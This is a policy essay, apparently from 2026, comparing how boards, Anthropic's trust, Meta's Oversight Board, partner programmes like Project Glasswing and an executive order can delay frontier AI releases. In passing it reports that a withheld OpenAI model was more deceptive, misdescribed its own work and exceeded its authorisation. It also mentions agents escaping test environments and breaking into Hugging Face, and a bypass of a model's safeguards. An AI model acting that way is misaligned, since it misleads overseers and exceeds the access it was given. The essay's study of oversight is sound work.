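The other large American developers have no comparable foundation. Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta are ordinary for-profit corporations, each with a class of stock that carries ten votes per share. Through these shares, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control the election of Alphabet's directors, and Mark Zuckerberg controls the election of Meta's. An independent director at either company can argue against a release, but the founders can replace that director at a later election.

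Elon Musk founded xAI as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, and the company gave up that status in 2024. It now belongs to SpaceX, which Musk also controls. OpenAI's company could not drop its mission as easily, because it would need the foundation's approval and would have to notify California first.

OpenAI also hopes to list its shares. A listing would make it easier for small stockholders to sue over how directors balance competing interests, as in the engineer's case. New stockholders would add to the pressure for growth, though under the current terms they could not appoint directors.

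### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which would have powered ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes described its own work inaccurately. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was less lazy but did not stay within its authorisation well enough. She described a trade-off, since a model that persists through obstacles may also go beyond what the user allowed.

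The decision had a commercial cost. It came just before OpenAI's developer conference, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* notes that Anthropic launched a rival model the same day. But OpenAI was under unusual pressure, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer and a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was days away. It also still had GPT-6 Astra to sell and planned to train the withheld model further. The episode shows that a developer can refuse to ship a finished product, but it doesn't show that a developer would do so without public attention or if its whole business depended on the launch.

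OpenAI's public statement did not say who decided to withhold the model. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the decision to the company and quotes Jain, without mentioning the board or the safety committee. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group normally reviews reports on the capabilities and safeguards of models that might cause severe harm. The group then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that such determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and that the foundation's committee oversees them. Executives therefore probably decided to withhold the model, though the committee could have overruled them if they had chosen to release it.

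OpenAI also writes this procedure itself. Its 2025 framework allows it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026. The new version may be stricter, but a hospital that relied on the old one could not make OpenAI keep it.

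Nobody outside OpenAI could easily have required the same decision. The attorneys general could have tried to enforce the foundation directors' duties, but only if they had learned of the test results in time. Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI in June and asked a court to stop new releases that lacked external safety checks. Federal officials had reviewed the earlier GPT-6 Astra, but NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reports that OpenAI took part voluntarily.

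Outsiders who wanted the model had no way to reverse the decision either. A security firm that hoped to use GPT-6.1 Astra to find flaws in its clients' software could not ask an independent body whether Jain's reasons were good. The company chose to give the public a short explanation after it had decided.

### The case for leaving the decision to boards

A board can know more than any outside body and act sooner. OpenAI said in 2024 that company leaders would brief the board's safety committee on test results before major releases. The committee also oversees development, so it can intervene while a model is still in internal use. It can discuss an unrepaired flaw in hospital software without alerting attackers, which would be difficult at a public hearing. It does not have to prove its case in court to halt a release, and a halt would protect people in every country, including those whose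 governments have no influence over OpenAI.

Any public institution would have trouble matching these advantages, but they depend on what the executives tell the committee and how much time its members have. In 2024 the committee had four members, including Kolter, who headed a university department, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran Quora. A small committee whose members have other jobs needs its own staff to question a technical report properly, and Not For Private Gain treats adequate resources as necessary for the committee to be effective.

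Critics also doubt that the foundation would ever use its power. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who calls its control "illusory" because he sees no evidence that the nonprofit has ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit came closest to providing a counterexample in November 2023, when its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within a week he was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him had gone. The board had the legal power to act, but staff and investors could make using it too damaging. Blocking one model would provoke less resistance than dismissing a chief executive, so the episode does not show that the committee would fail.

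A board can bind only its own company, so competition limits even a determined board. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that OpenAI argued in November 2026 for shared safety thresholds, so that careful companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage.

### The White House Accord

The day after OpenAI confirmed its decision, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reports that the accord relies on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee the arrangement.

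The committee could help at companies where no group of directors has had clear responsibility for safety. It would give worried staff someone above the chief executive to approach, and an auditor could check what management told the committee. But its members would still be directors, and at Meta they would owe their seats to Zuckerberg's votes.

The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that ignored its auditor or abolished its committee would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but the hospital could not force the company to restore either. OpenAI's agreement with California is easier to enforce because the attorney general can take a dispute over it to a San Francisco court.

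## Trusts and outside bodies created by companies

At most AI companies, directors answer to founders and other stockholders. Anthropic and Meta have each added a body whose members neither work for the company nor sit on its board. Anthropic's trustees choose most of its directors, while Meta's Oversight Board rules on what people may post on its platforms. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. A hospital worried about a release would want to know whether any of these people must consider its concerns.

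### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

An ordinary trust holds property for particular people, its beneficiaries, who can complain if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, created in 2023, is a purpose trust under Delaware law, which means it has a goal instead of beneficiaries. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped Anthropic draft the arrangement, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this goal matches the company's own. The trustees must use their powers so that Anthropic combines profit with developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and with the interests of the people its conduct affects. Nobody has a beneficiary's rights under the trust, even though its goal includes benefiting humanity.

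The trust's power comes from a single Class T share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, the share has no economic rights and generally does not vote on ordinary stockholder questions. It lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board, currently four of seven directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves. They would have to find directors willing to do it.

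Anthropic's trust has places for five trustees, none of whom has a financial stake in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first five after what the company describes as a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees choose new ones after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that the trustees had chosen Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, and that two of the original five had left. Anthropic says the trustees have also appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. The published rules give the public no part in these choices.

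At first the trust could elect only one of the five directors. According to the business ethicist Ewan Kingston, its appointees became a majority on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), records that another director, Jay Kreps, resigned in May and that his seat was still empty on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties. If the trust's three had wanted to delay a launch and the others had not, Amodei could normally have let it go ahead. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat.

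### What the trustees learn before a release

Anthropic has to tell the trustees in advance about some actions that could greatly change the company. According to loops, the actions listed in the company's charter include transferring a majority of the shares and transferring a sufficiently capable model. An ordinary launch is probably not a transfer, because the model stays under Anthropic's control, but publishing the weights might be.

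Morley and colleagues write that the trustees also have a broad right to request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse if answering would expose confidential customer information or take clearly unreasonable effort. Trustees can therefore probably get the results of a worrying test, but only if they know to ask. Neither this account nor Anthropic's 2023 description mentions a duty to send them the test results before each release.

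*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the S-1 expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. In 2023 Anthropic expected them to deal mainly with long-range questions, such as whether the company's leaders had good reason to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first. The directors are closer to individual releases. *Who controls powerful AI?* (The Standard, 2026) reports that the members of the board's safety and risk committee in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. The trust appears to have appointed both.

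### From a hospital's objection to a changed release

Suppose Anthropic is about to release a model that can break into a hospital's records system. The hospital could change the release through the trust only if all of the following happened.

| Step | Who decides | Why the hospital cannot compel it |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital learns of the planned release | Anthropic | The trust's notice rights belong to the trustees |
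| The trustees consider its objection | The trustees | The published rules contain no complaints procedure |
| The trustees obtain the test results | The trustees and Anthropic | Only the trustees can ask for them |
| The trustees press the directors to act | The trustees | The hospital is not a beneficiary of the trust |
| The board delays the release | A majority of the directors | Directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders |
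| The hospital gets reasons | Anthropic | The published rules require none |

The trustees may still take a letter from the hospital seriously. Their chair, Neil Buddy Shah, comes from global health and would understand why a ward cannot switch off its computers for a week. But the trustees' strongest power is to replace directors, which is slow and disruptive, and a new director might take office after the launch. A security firm that Anthropic left out of Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for selected partners, would also depend on the trustees' willingness to act.

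### Whether stockholders can overrule the trust

Most of the public argument about Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is over whether investors can override it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that stockholders may be able to overrule or end the trust, and criticizes Anthropic for not publishing the details. Fortune (2026) describes a paper that favored Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's but warned that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. An Anthropic employee has said, however, that the trust's power to appoint a majority of the board cannot change without the trust's consent.

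Anthropic's own description supports the critics. Under the "failsafe" provisions it describes, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement. Anthropic said it included these provisions because the trust was an experiment, and people rarely get experiments right on the first try. Morley and colleagues list two other ways to change the trust, both requiring the trustees' consent. The trustees can agree on a change with the stockholders, or they could agree on one with the directors until the trust gained the power to elect a board majority. The supermajority needed to act without the trustees grows as the trust gains power, but neither description gives a percentage.

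The charter supports the employee's claim. In the version in force in early October 2026, loops found no clause that let stockholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock requires the consent of the trust and of supermajorities of several classes of stock. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier version, reached much the same reading, though its author thought the result seemed crazy and suspected a misunderstanding.

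Both sides could be right, because the trust has its own rules in a separate trust agreement. If stockholders can rewrite that agreement, they could install trustees who would give the consent the charter requires. loops also infers that any way of dismantling the trust must be in the agreement rather than the charter. By 7 October, Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor a voting agreement that may restrict whom the trust appoints to the board. The charter therefore protected the trust from a simple amendment but probably not from a very large majority of stockholders. Outsiders could not check how large that majority would have to be, which is the number they would most need to judge how well the trust can resist investors.

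### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the seven co-founders jointly hold a Class F share with 50.1% of the vote. That vote covers general stockholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Investors bought Class A shares, which carry the other 49.9%.

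After the listing, outside investors probably can no longer overrule the trust by themselves, which makes one of the critics' worries less pressing. Amazon and Google each own a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, but both receive shares without general voting rights. However, insiders may now be able to overrule the trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can do so together. Employees vote on a few special matters through Class E shares, and an employee's share of those votes depends almost entirely on how much stock employees have pledged to charity.

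If that reading is correct, the employee's assurance does not hold for the listed company. The trust's power then depends partly on the restraint of the founders, who have far more money at stake than the trustees. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists more than 240 million shares for each founder, including some stock options. At the offer price of $83 reported in Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026), each holding was worth roughly $20 billion.

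The founders' control could eventually end. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a 450-day transition begins if fewer than three founders remain in their voting company for 90 days in a row. After the transition, the founders' and employees' special shares disappear, and thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic. Directors would also start serving staggered three-year terms, which makes a board slower to replace. The trustees would have more power than they do now, but the hospital's influence over them would not increase.

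The Standard reports that the trust's control over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempt such companies from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on that committee.

Members of the public can now buy shares in Anthropic. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reports that the company set aside up to 20% of the offering for small investors. Even if they bought that full allocation, they would together own about 1.5% of the company, and buying shares would give an individual no better chance of delaying a release.

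### Binding the company and answering to the public

Suppose that Anthropic published every agreement, nobody could amend the trust, and the trustees always put the mission first. The trust would then bind the company to its mission about as firmly as a legal structure can. Suppose a director then tells these trustees about the model that can break into hospital records. They weigh the danger against the model's potential benefit to patients, assume that hospitals can repair their software within a week, and allow the release. The repair takes three months. The trustees have acted honestly and within their purpose, but the hospital could have corrected their mistake if anyone had been required to consult it.

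A trust can therefore keep a company faithful to its mission without answering to the public. In Bovens's terms, the five trustees are a forum, meaning that the directors are accountable to them. The trustees themselves answer to one another when their terms end, and to Anthropic and its larger long-term stockholders, who may enforce the trust in court.

It is also uncertain how firmly the trust binds Anthropic in practice. Anthropic warns investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, which should make it harder for them to claim surprise when it does. But thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The company has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal. Even directors who need not fear a stockholder vote have to find that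 money, and the company earns no revenue from a model it withholds.

### The case for insulation

Defenders of the trust can reply that answering to outsiders would defeat its purpose. Anthropic bases its case on externalities, the costs and benefits of a transaction to people who did not agree to it. Directors who answer only to stockholders have little reason to count those effects, but trustees who own no stock can consider the public's interest without losing money when a launch is late. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would not "bend to either business or political pressure".

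Insulating trustees from politics has value. If the administration had been able to replace Anthropic's trustees, they might have pushed the company to give in when the Department of Defense demanded fewer limits on Claude in February 2026. A company could also misuse a complaints procedure to delay a rival's launch.

These are good reasons to let trustees make up their own minds, but they do not justify trustees hearing nobody and giving no reasons. Two of the trustees have worked in independent institutions that must still hear from others and explain their decisions. The Supreme Court of California, where Cuéllar sat, hears the parties and publishes its opinions. The Federal Reserve, which Bernanke led, publishes minutes of its meetings on interest rates, and its chair testifies before Congress, whose members have no vote at those meetings. Anthropic's trustees could similarly take written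 evidence from hospitals, make the decision themselves, and publish their reasons once disclosure would no longer help attackers.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta funds an Oversight Board that reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. A user who has exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the board to take the case, and anyone may comment on the cases it selects. The board publishes its decisions with reasons. Meta has promised to carry out each ruling on a post unless that would break the law, but it can reject the board's broader policy recommendations.

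The Oversight Board's best-known case concerned Donald Trump, whom Facebook suspended after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The board upheld the suspension but objected that the company's rules did not allow for indefinite suspensions, and gave the company six months to reconsider. Facebook then set the suspension at two years. The board has much less influence over general policy. When Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking programme in January 2025, the board could comment on the change but not reverse it.

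Meta funds the Oversight Board through a separate trust, to which it promised an initial $130 million in 2019. The published agreement (Oversight Board, 2026) describes an irrevocable Delaware trust, so Meta cannot simply take the money back. The trust will eventually run out of money unless Meta or someone else adds more. Its terms can also change, and were amended in June and December 2025. Outsiders can read the agreement, whereas Anthropic's trust agreement was still private in early October 2026.

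The hospital could not use the board against a dangerous model, because the board's remit covers content on Meta's platforms. If Meta published the weights of a model that could steal patient records, the hospital would have no post to complain about. The board also normally acts after the company has decided, which is too late for published weights. A version for AI would have to hear objections before publication, and its members would need their own technical staff.

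### Embedded evaluators

In a September essay quoted by Moran, Amodei argued that even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. In thezvi's reading of the S-1, Anthropic will give evaluators the employee-level access it pledged but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

An evaluator who reads internal test results every week would have an advantage over a trustee, because she would not have to guess what to ask for. She might notice months before launch that a model can break into hospital software. She might also spot agents escaping from their test environment, as OpenAI's did in 2026, and could check whether managers had told the board the truth.

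What the evaluator could do about the flaw depends on the terms of her appointment. If the company selects and pays her and can end her access, she has a reason to avoid conflict with it. She may also come to share the outlook of the people she works beside. Either can lead to capture, in which an overseer comes to serve those it oversees. Some confidentiality is necessary until the flaw is repaired, but a broad confidentiality agreement could stop her from warning the hospital. Access alone does not let evaluators stop a release, but the pledges would be much more useful to outsiders if evaluators could report to a public authority without the company's permission and publish their conclusions even when the details had to stay secret.

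### The five powers under each arrangement

The table shows what each arrangement gives someone outside the company.

| Power | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Meta's Oversight Board | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| To know in time | No, though trustees get notice of some actions | No, cases normally follow Meta's decision | Only if evaluators may warn outsiders |
| To be heard | No | Yes, through appeals and comments on selected cases | No |
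| To get reasons | No | Yes, in published decisions | Only if evaluators may publish |
| Independent review | Partly, but outsiders cannot start it | Yes, for selected cases about content | Partly, depending on who appoints and pays them |
| To change or stop the decision | Only indirectly, if trustees and directors choose to act | Yes for individual posts, no for model releases | No |

Anthropic could improve its arrangements without weakening the trustees. It could let affected organisations submit evidence to the trustees, require itself to show the trustees the test results before a major release, and have the trustees publish a short explanation afterwards. If Anthropic adopted these rules only as company policy, it could drop them when a rival pulled ahead. An agreement with a state, like the one OpenAI signed with California's attorney general, would make them harder to drop.

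## Lists of partners who get a model first

Since April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have let selected outsiders use some models earlier than the public, or with fewer restrictions, to look for flaws in software. A model that finds a flaw in hospital software can help the supplier repair it or a criminal exploit it. If the supplier gets the model first, it may finish the repair before the criminal has anything similar.

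### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

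Anthropic instead gave the model to a group of partners, under the name Project Glasswing. It named eleven: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use it to search their own and open-source software for flaws and to stage attacks on their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens (small chunks of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

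In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of their software could be catastrophic, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements, which the announcement did not list. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new participants.

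Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had repaired 75 of them, and some maintainers asked it to slow down. The number repaired was low partly because many of the reports were recent, but it still shows why the people who do the repairs need a say in how long a head start lasts. In June Anthropic expected many other developers to have similar models within six to twelve months.

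On 6 October Anthropic let a much wider group of security workers apply to use its most capable models through its Cyber Verification Program. It moved the Glasswing members into the programme's top tier.

### OpenAI's trusted-access programmes

OpenAI criticised hand-picking defenders. CyberScoop quotes it as saying that it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Individuals and organisations can apply to its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which now operates as Daybreak. Approved users get a model that refuses fewer security requests, but buying a contract does not guarantee approval. OpenAI says it considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

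GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level of cyber capability. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 September that only a handful of partners would get its most advanced cyber features at first. OpenAI said that access through Daybreak Blue, the lower tier, would follow. In late November, Blue customers could use Astra only with its standard safeguards unless their organisation was also approved for the higher tier, Daybreak Red.

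By the end of November the two companies offered these tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack software |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
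| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work similar to Anthropic's first tier |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Break-in tests and research with specialised cyber models |

### What a partner can do about a wider release

*Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, an essay by someone who helped design Meta's Oversight Board, describes the Glasswing partners as testing and vetting the model before public release. Anthropic gave them the narrower job of finding and repairing weaknesses in their own systems. A bank can do that well without considering whether the model should go on sale. Partners can still report what the model did and advise Anthropic, and the company says it worked closely with them before the June expansion.

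Quartz (2026) reports that the original terms required partners to keep their findings inside the programme. Partners had asked for confidentiality themselves, according to an Anthropic statement in teiss' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*. Since May, Anthropic has let them share findings, tools and code with regulators, the press and the public, provided they follow responsible disclosure, the practice of withholding details of a flaw while its owner repairs it. It is less clear whether a partner may publish its objections to a planned release.

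No published term gives a partner a formal way to object to a launch, and the essay notes that Glasswing has no binding authority to block one. OpenAI's Daybreak terms cover what customers may do with a model but give them no say in decisions about other users.

A large partner may also influence releases through its access to government officials. On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) recounts that three days later Amazon told senior White House officials about a way around those safeguards. In response, the government imposed export controls, and Anthropic temporarily withdrew both Fable and Mythos. A hospital with the same evidence would probably have found it harder to reach those officials.

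### Who gets chosen and who bears the risk

Several Glasswing partners have a financial interest in Anthropic's success. Amazon and Google own large stakes in the company, and Anthropic has expanded a deal with Google and Broadcom for computing power. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Mythos to participants through their cloud services. These ties give partners a reason to avoid a public quarrel with Anthropic. But so much of the world's software depends on these companies that almost any sensible list would include them, so the ties do not show that Anthropic chose badly.

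The ties matter more for borderline companies. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so early access to Mythos could give them an advantage over a small security firm that had to wait. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. An excluded firm could not tell whether it had failed a security test or just knew nobody at Anthropic.

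Anthropic has since answered part of this complaint. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists the evidence each kind of applicant needs. A small testing firm without the usual accreditation can be considered if it has a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and proof of recent work. Meeting these requirements does not guarantee approval, but a rejected firm at least knows what it could improve.

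People outside the programme bear risks they did not help to assess. A partner may fix its own product in April and see no reason to delay a wider release in June, while a supplier without access has not started fixing its own. The partners are also poorly placed to represent that supplier's customers, because they may not know who those customers are.

A company that chooses partners also influences which countries can defend themselves. The figure of 100 million people affected describes most of the organisations Anthropic added in June and was not a stated minimum, but choosing on that basis favours large countries and global suppliers. An attack on every hospital in a country of five million would fall far short of that figure. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity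 agency received access, which may help their smaller members. A country outside both depends on its suppliers being on the list. The US government also helps review every application for Anthropic's top tier, so a foreign electricity company that wants to test its grid depends on Washington as well as on Anthropic.

The Stimson Center argues that such restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and American agencies, and may push other countries towards Chinese models. It would put more effort into faster repairs and stronger systems, partly because it expects openly available models to match Mythos within a year. It concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. The two approaches complement each other, because a head start is most useful to organisations that can make repairs quickly.

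### Speed, secrecy and self-governance

Anthropic could not have held a public hearing on every partner and still used its head start well. In April it already had evidence of flaws in software that billions of people use, and each week spent arguing over partners would have left those flaws unfixed. It could also reach the large suppliers through existing business relationships. The need for speed justifies choosing the first few partners privately, but that justification weakens once a programme has run for months.

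Secrecy about unrepaired flaws is easier to defend, and it can extend to the names of small partners, which attackers could use to decide where to look. But Anthropic can keep flaws secret without hiding how it chooses partners. Its October rules show that a company can publish criteria without revealing any particular flaw.

*Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* offers the most ambitious defence, calling Glasswing the most robust attempt yet at self-governance for frontier models. A broad coalition has more expertise than one company, and its members could refuse to buy or host a model that they considered dangerous. The essay points to the American nuclear industry, whose companies formed a joint safety organisation after the Three Mile Island accident because a meltdown at one plant would hurt them all. In its view, an industry that governs itself is more credible when

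- independent experts judge the members,
- staying out is costly,
- nearly everyone takes part, and
- a regulator, insurer or court stands behind the judgements.

Glasswing had the expertise, but Anthropic chose the experts and could remove them. OpenAI did not join, and no regulator or court enforced the partners' advice. The essay accepts most of these weaknesses and warns that a badly designed version could become a cartel, with competitors begging for permission to release their models. It proposes an independent board with its own funding. Companies would publicly promise to follow the board's findings, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could treat a broken promise as deception. This would make the arrangement much stronger, though the agency, not the people at risk, would decide whether to act.

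Even a well-run partner list applies only to developers who choose to have one. *After Mythos*, by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls Anthropic's restraint responsible but notes that little would compel the next developer to act the same way.

### Two hospitals

Suppose two hospitals use different record systems, each with a flaw that lets an intruder copy every patient's file. Hospital A's supplier is a Glasswing partner and gets the model on 7 April. The supplier finds the flaw in a week and takes two more to write a fix. The hospital needs another three weeks to install it without closing wards, so its records are safe on 19 May.

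Hospital B's supplier has 40 employees and is not on the list. It searches its software with public models, which find other flaws but miss this one. On 21 August Anthropic lets Enterprise customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). If the supplier buys that plan at once and the work takes the same six weeks, Hospital B is safe on 2 October. If criminals got a comparable model on 1 September, they would have a month to steal B's records, while A's would already be safe.

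Hospital B would not have been better off if A's supplier had also been denied the model. It may even benefit from the list, because both hospitals use operating systems that the partners have repaired. But Hospital B can fairly complain that nobody was required to consider its supplier when choosing partners, or its unrepaired records when deciding on a wider release.

The May change in the confidentiality terms could also matter to B if the flaw is in a component that both suppliers use. The original terms might have required A's supplier to keep its discovery within the programme. The new terms allow it to warn B's supplier but don't require it to, and the two suppliers compete for the same customers.

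### Criteria, appeals and public-interest seats

If the criteria were published, B's supplier could show that it had been overlooked, and outsiders could criticise the criteria themselves. For example, they could point out that a rule based only on the number of people affected would still exclude the supplier, while one that also considered how long its customers need for repairs might admit it.

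An appeal would help if Anthropic or OpenAI applied its criteria badly. Anthropic currently lets a rejected organisation reapply after seven days, but the new application goes to the same company. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a support worker told a security researcher that the programme "does not support retries or appeals" and that OpenAI could not tell him why verification had failed. OpenAI later said it was still looking into his case, and one exchange with an individual applicant may not reflect how it treats organisations. A useful appeal would go to someone the developer did not employ and be decided within days, since B's supplier would gain little from winning in October.

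Seats for public-interest bodies would address a different problem, because B itself has no use for direct access to the model. A hospital association could tell the developer how many hospitals had installed a fix, and a security agency from a small country could speak for suppliers that no large partner knows. Members of these bodies could keep individual flaws secret but should be free to say publicly that a release is premature. Like embedded evaluators, they might become reluctant to criticise a developer that paid them.

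All three reforms would depend on the developer's goodwill if it could cancel them. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over work like Glasswing's, but in October it moved the members into a programme it runs itself. Even a contract that secured all three reforms would not by itself let anyone delay a launch. If the hospital association warned that B needed another month and the developer refused to wait, the association would have to look for a public authority with the power to order a delay.

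## Review by the executive branch before release

In the United States, the executive branch has come closest to ordering such a delay. In the summer of 2026, it forced two Anthropic models offline and persuaded OpenAI to hold back one of its own. Officials did not publish the standard they applied, and a hospital, for example, had no right to be heard by either those officials or Anthropic's trustees.

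### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Section 3 of the order (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) gives agencies 60 days to set up a four-part review.

1. The Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments lead work on a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can carry out or assist cyberattacks.
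2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The director consults other officials first.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

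The benchmark concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

The 30 days end when partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order sets no date for wider release, so the government and a few partners could keep a model to themselves indefinitely. The order also doesn't settle what happens if officials need more time or still disagree with the developer after 30 days. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), media reports credit the venture capitalist David Sacks with getting the order postponed, and he dropped his opposition once the period was shortened. Sacks had already left his post as the White House's AI adviser.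 A hospital that wanted the full 90 days had no comparable influence over the draft.

Section 3 also states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that the president would need a statute to impose one, and the order invokes none.

Under section 5, the order creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity by any party against the United States". Executive orders routinely contain this clause, but it means that if the NSA never examines a dangerous model, a hospital cannot use the order to make it do so. The review may also not last, since a later president can revoke the order. Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI on the day he took office.

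The order offers hospitals some practical help. It tells the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to make defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate, easier for organisations such as rural hospitals to get. It also tells the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and decides which repairs are most urgent. A good clearinghouse might protect a hospital better than a hearing would. However, hospitals would have no claim to any of this help. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse, and the Brennan Center says CISA had lost a third of its staff.

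### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

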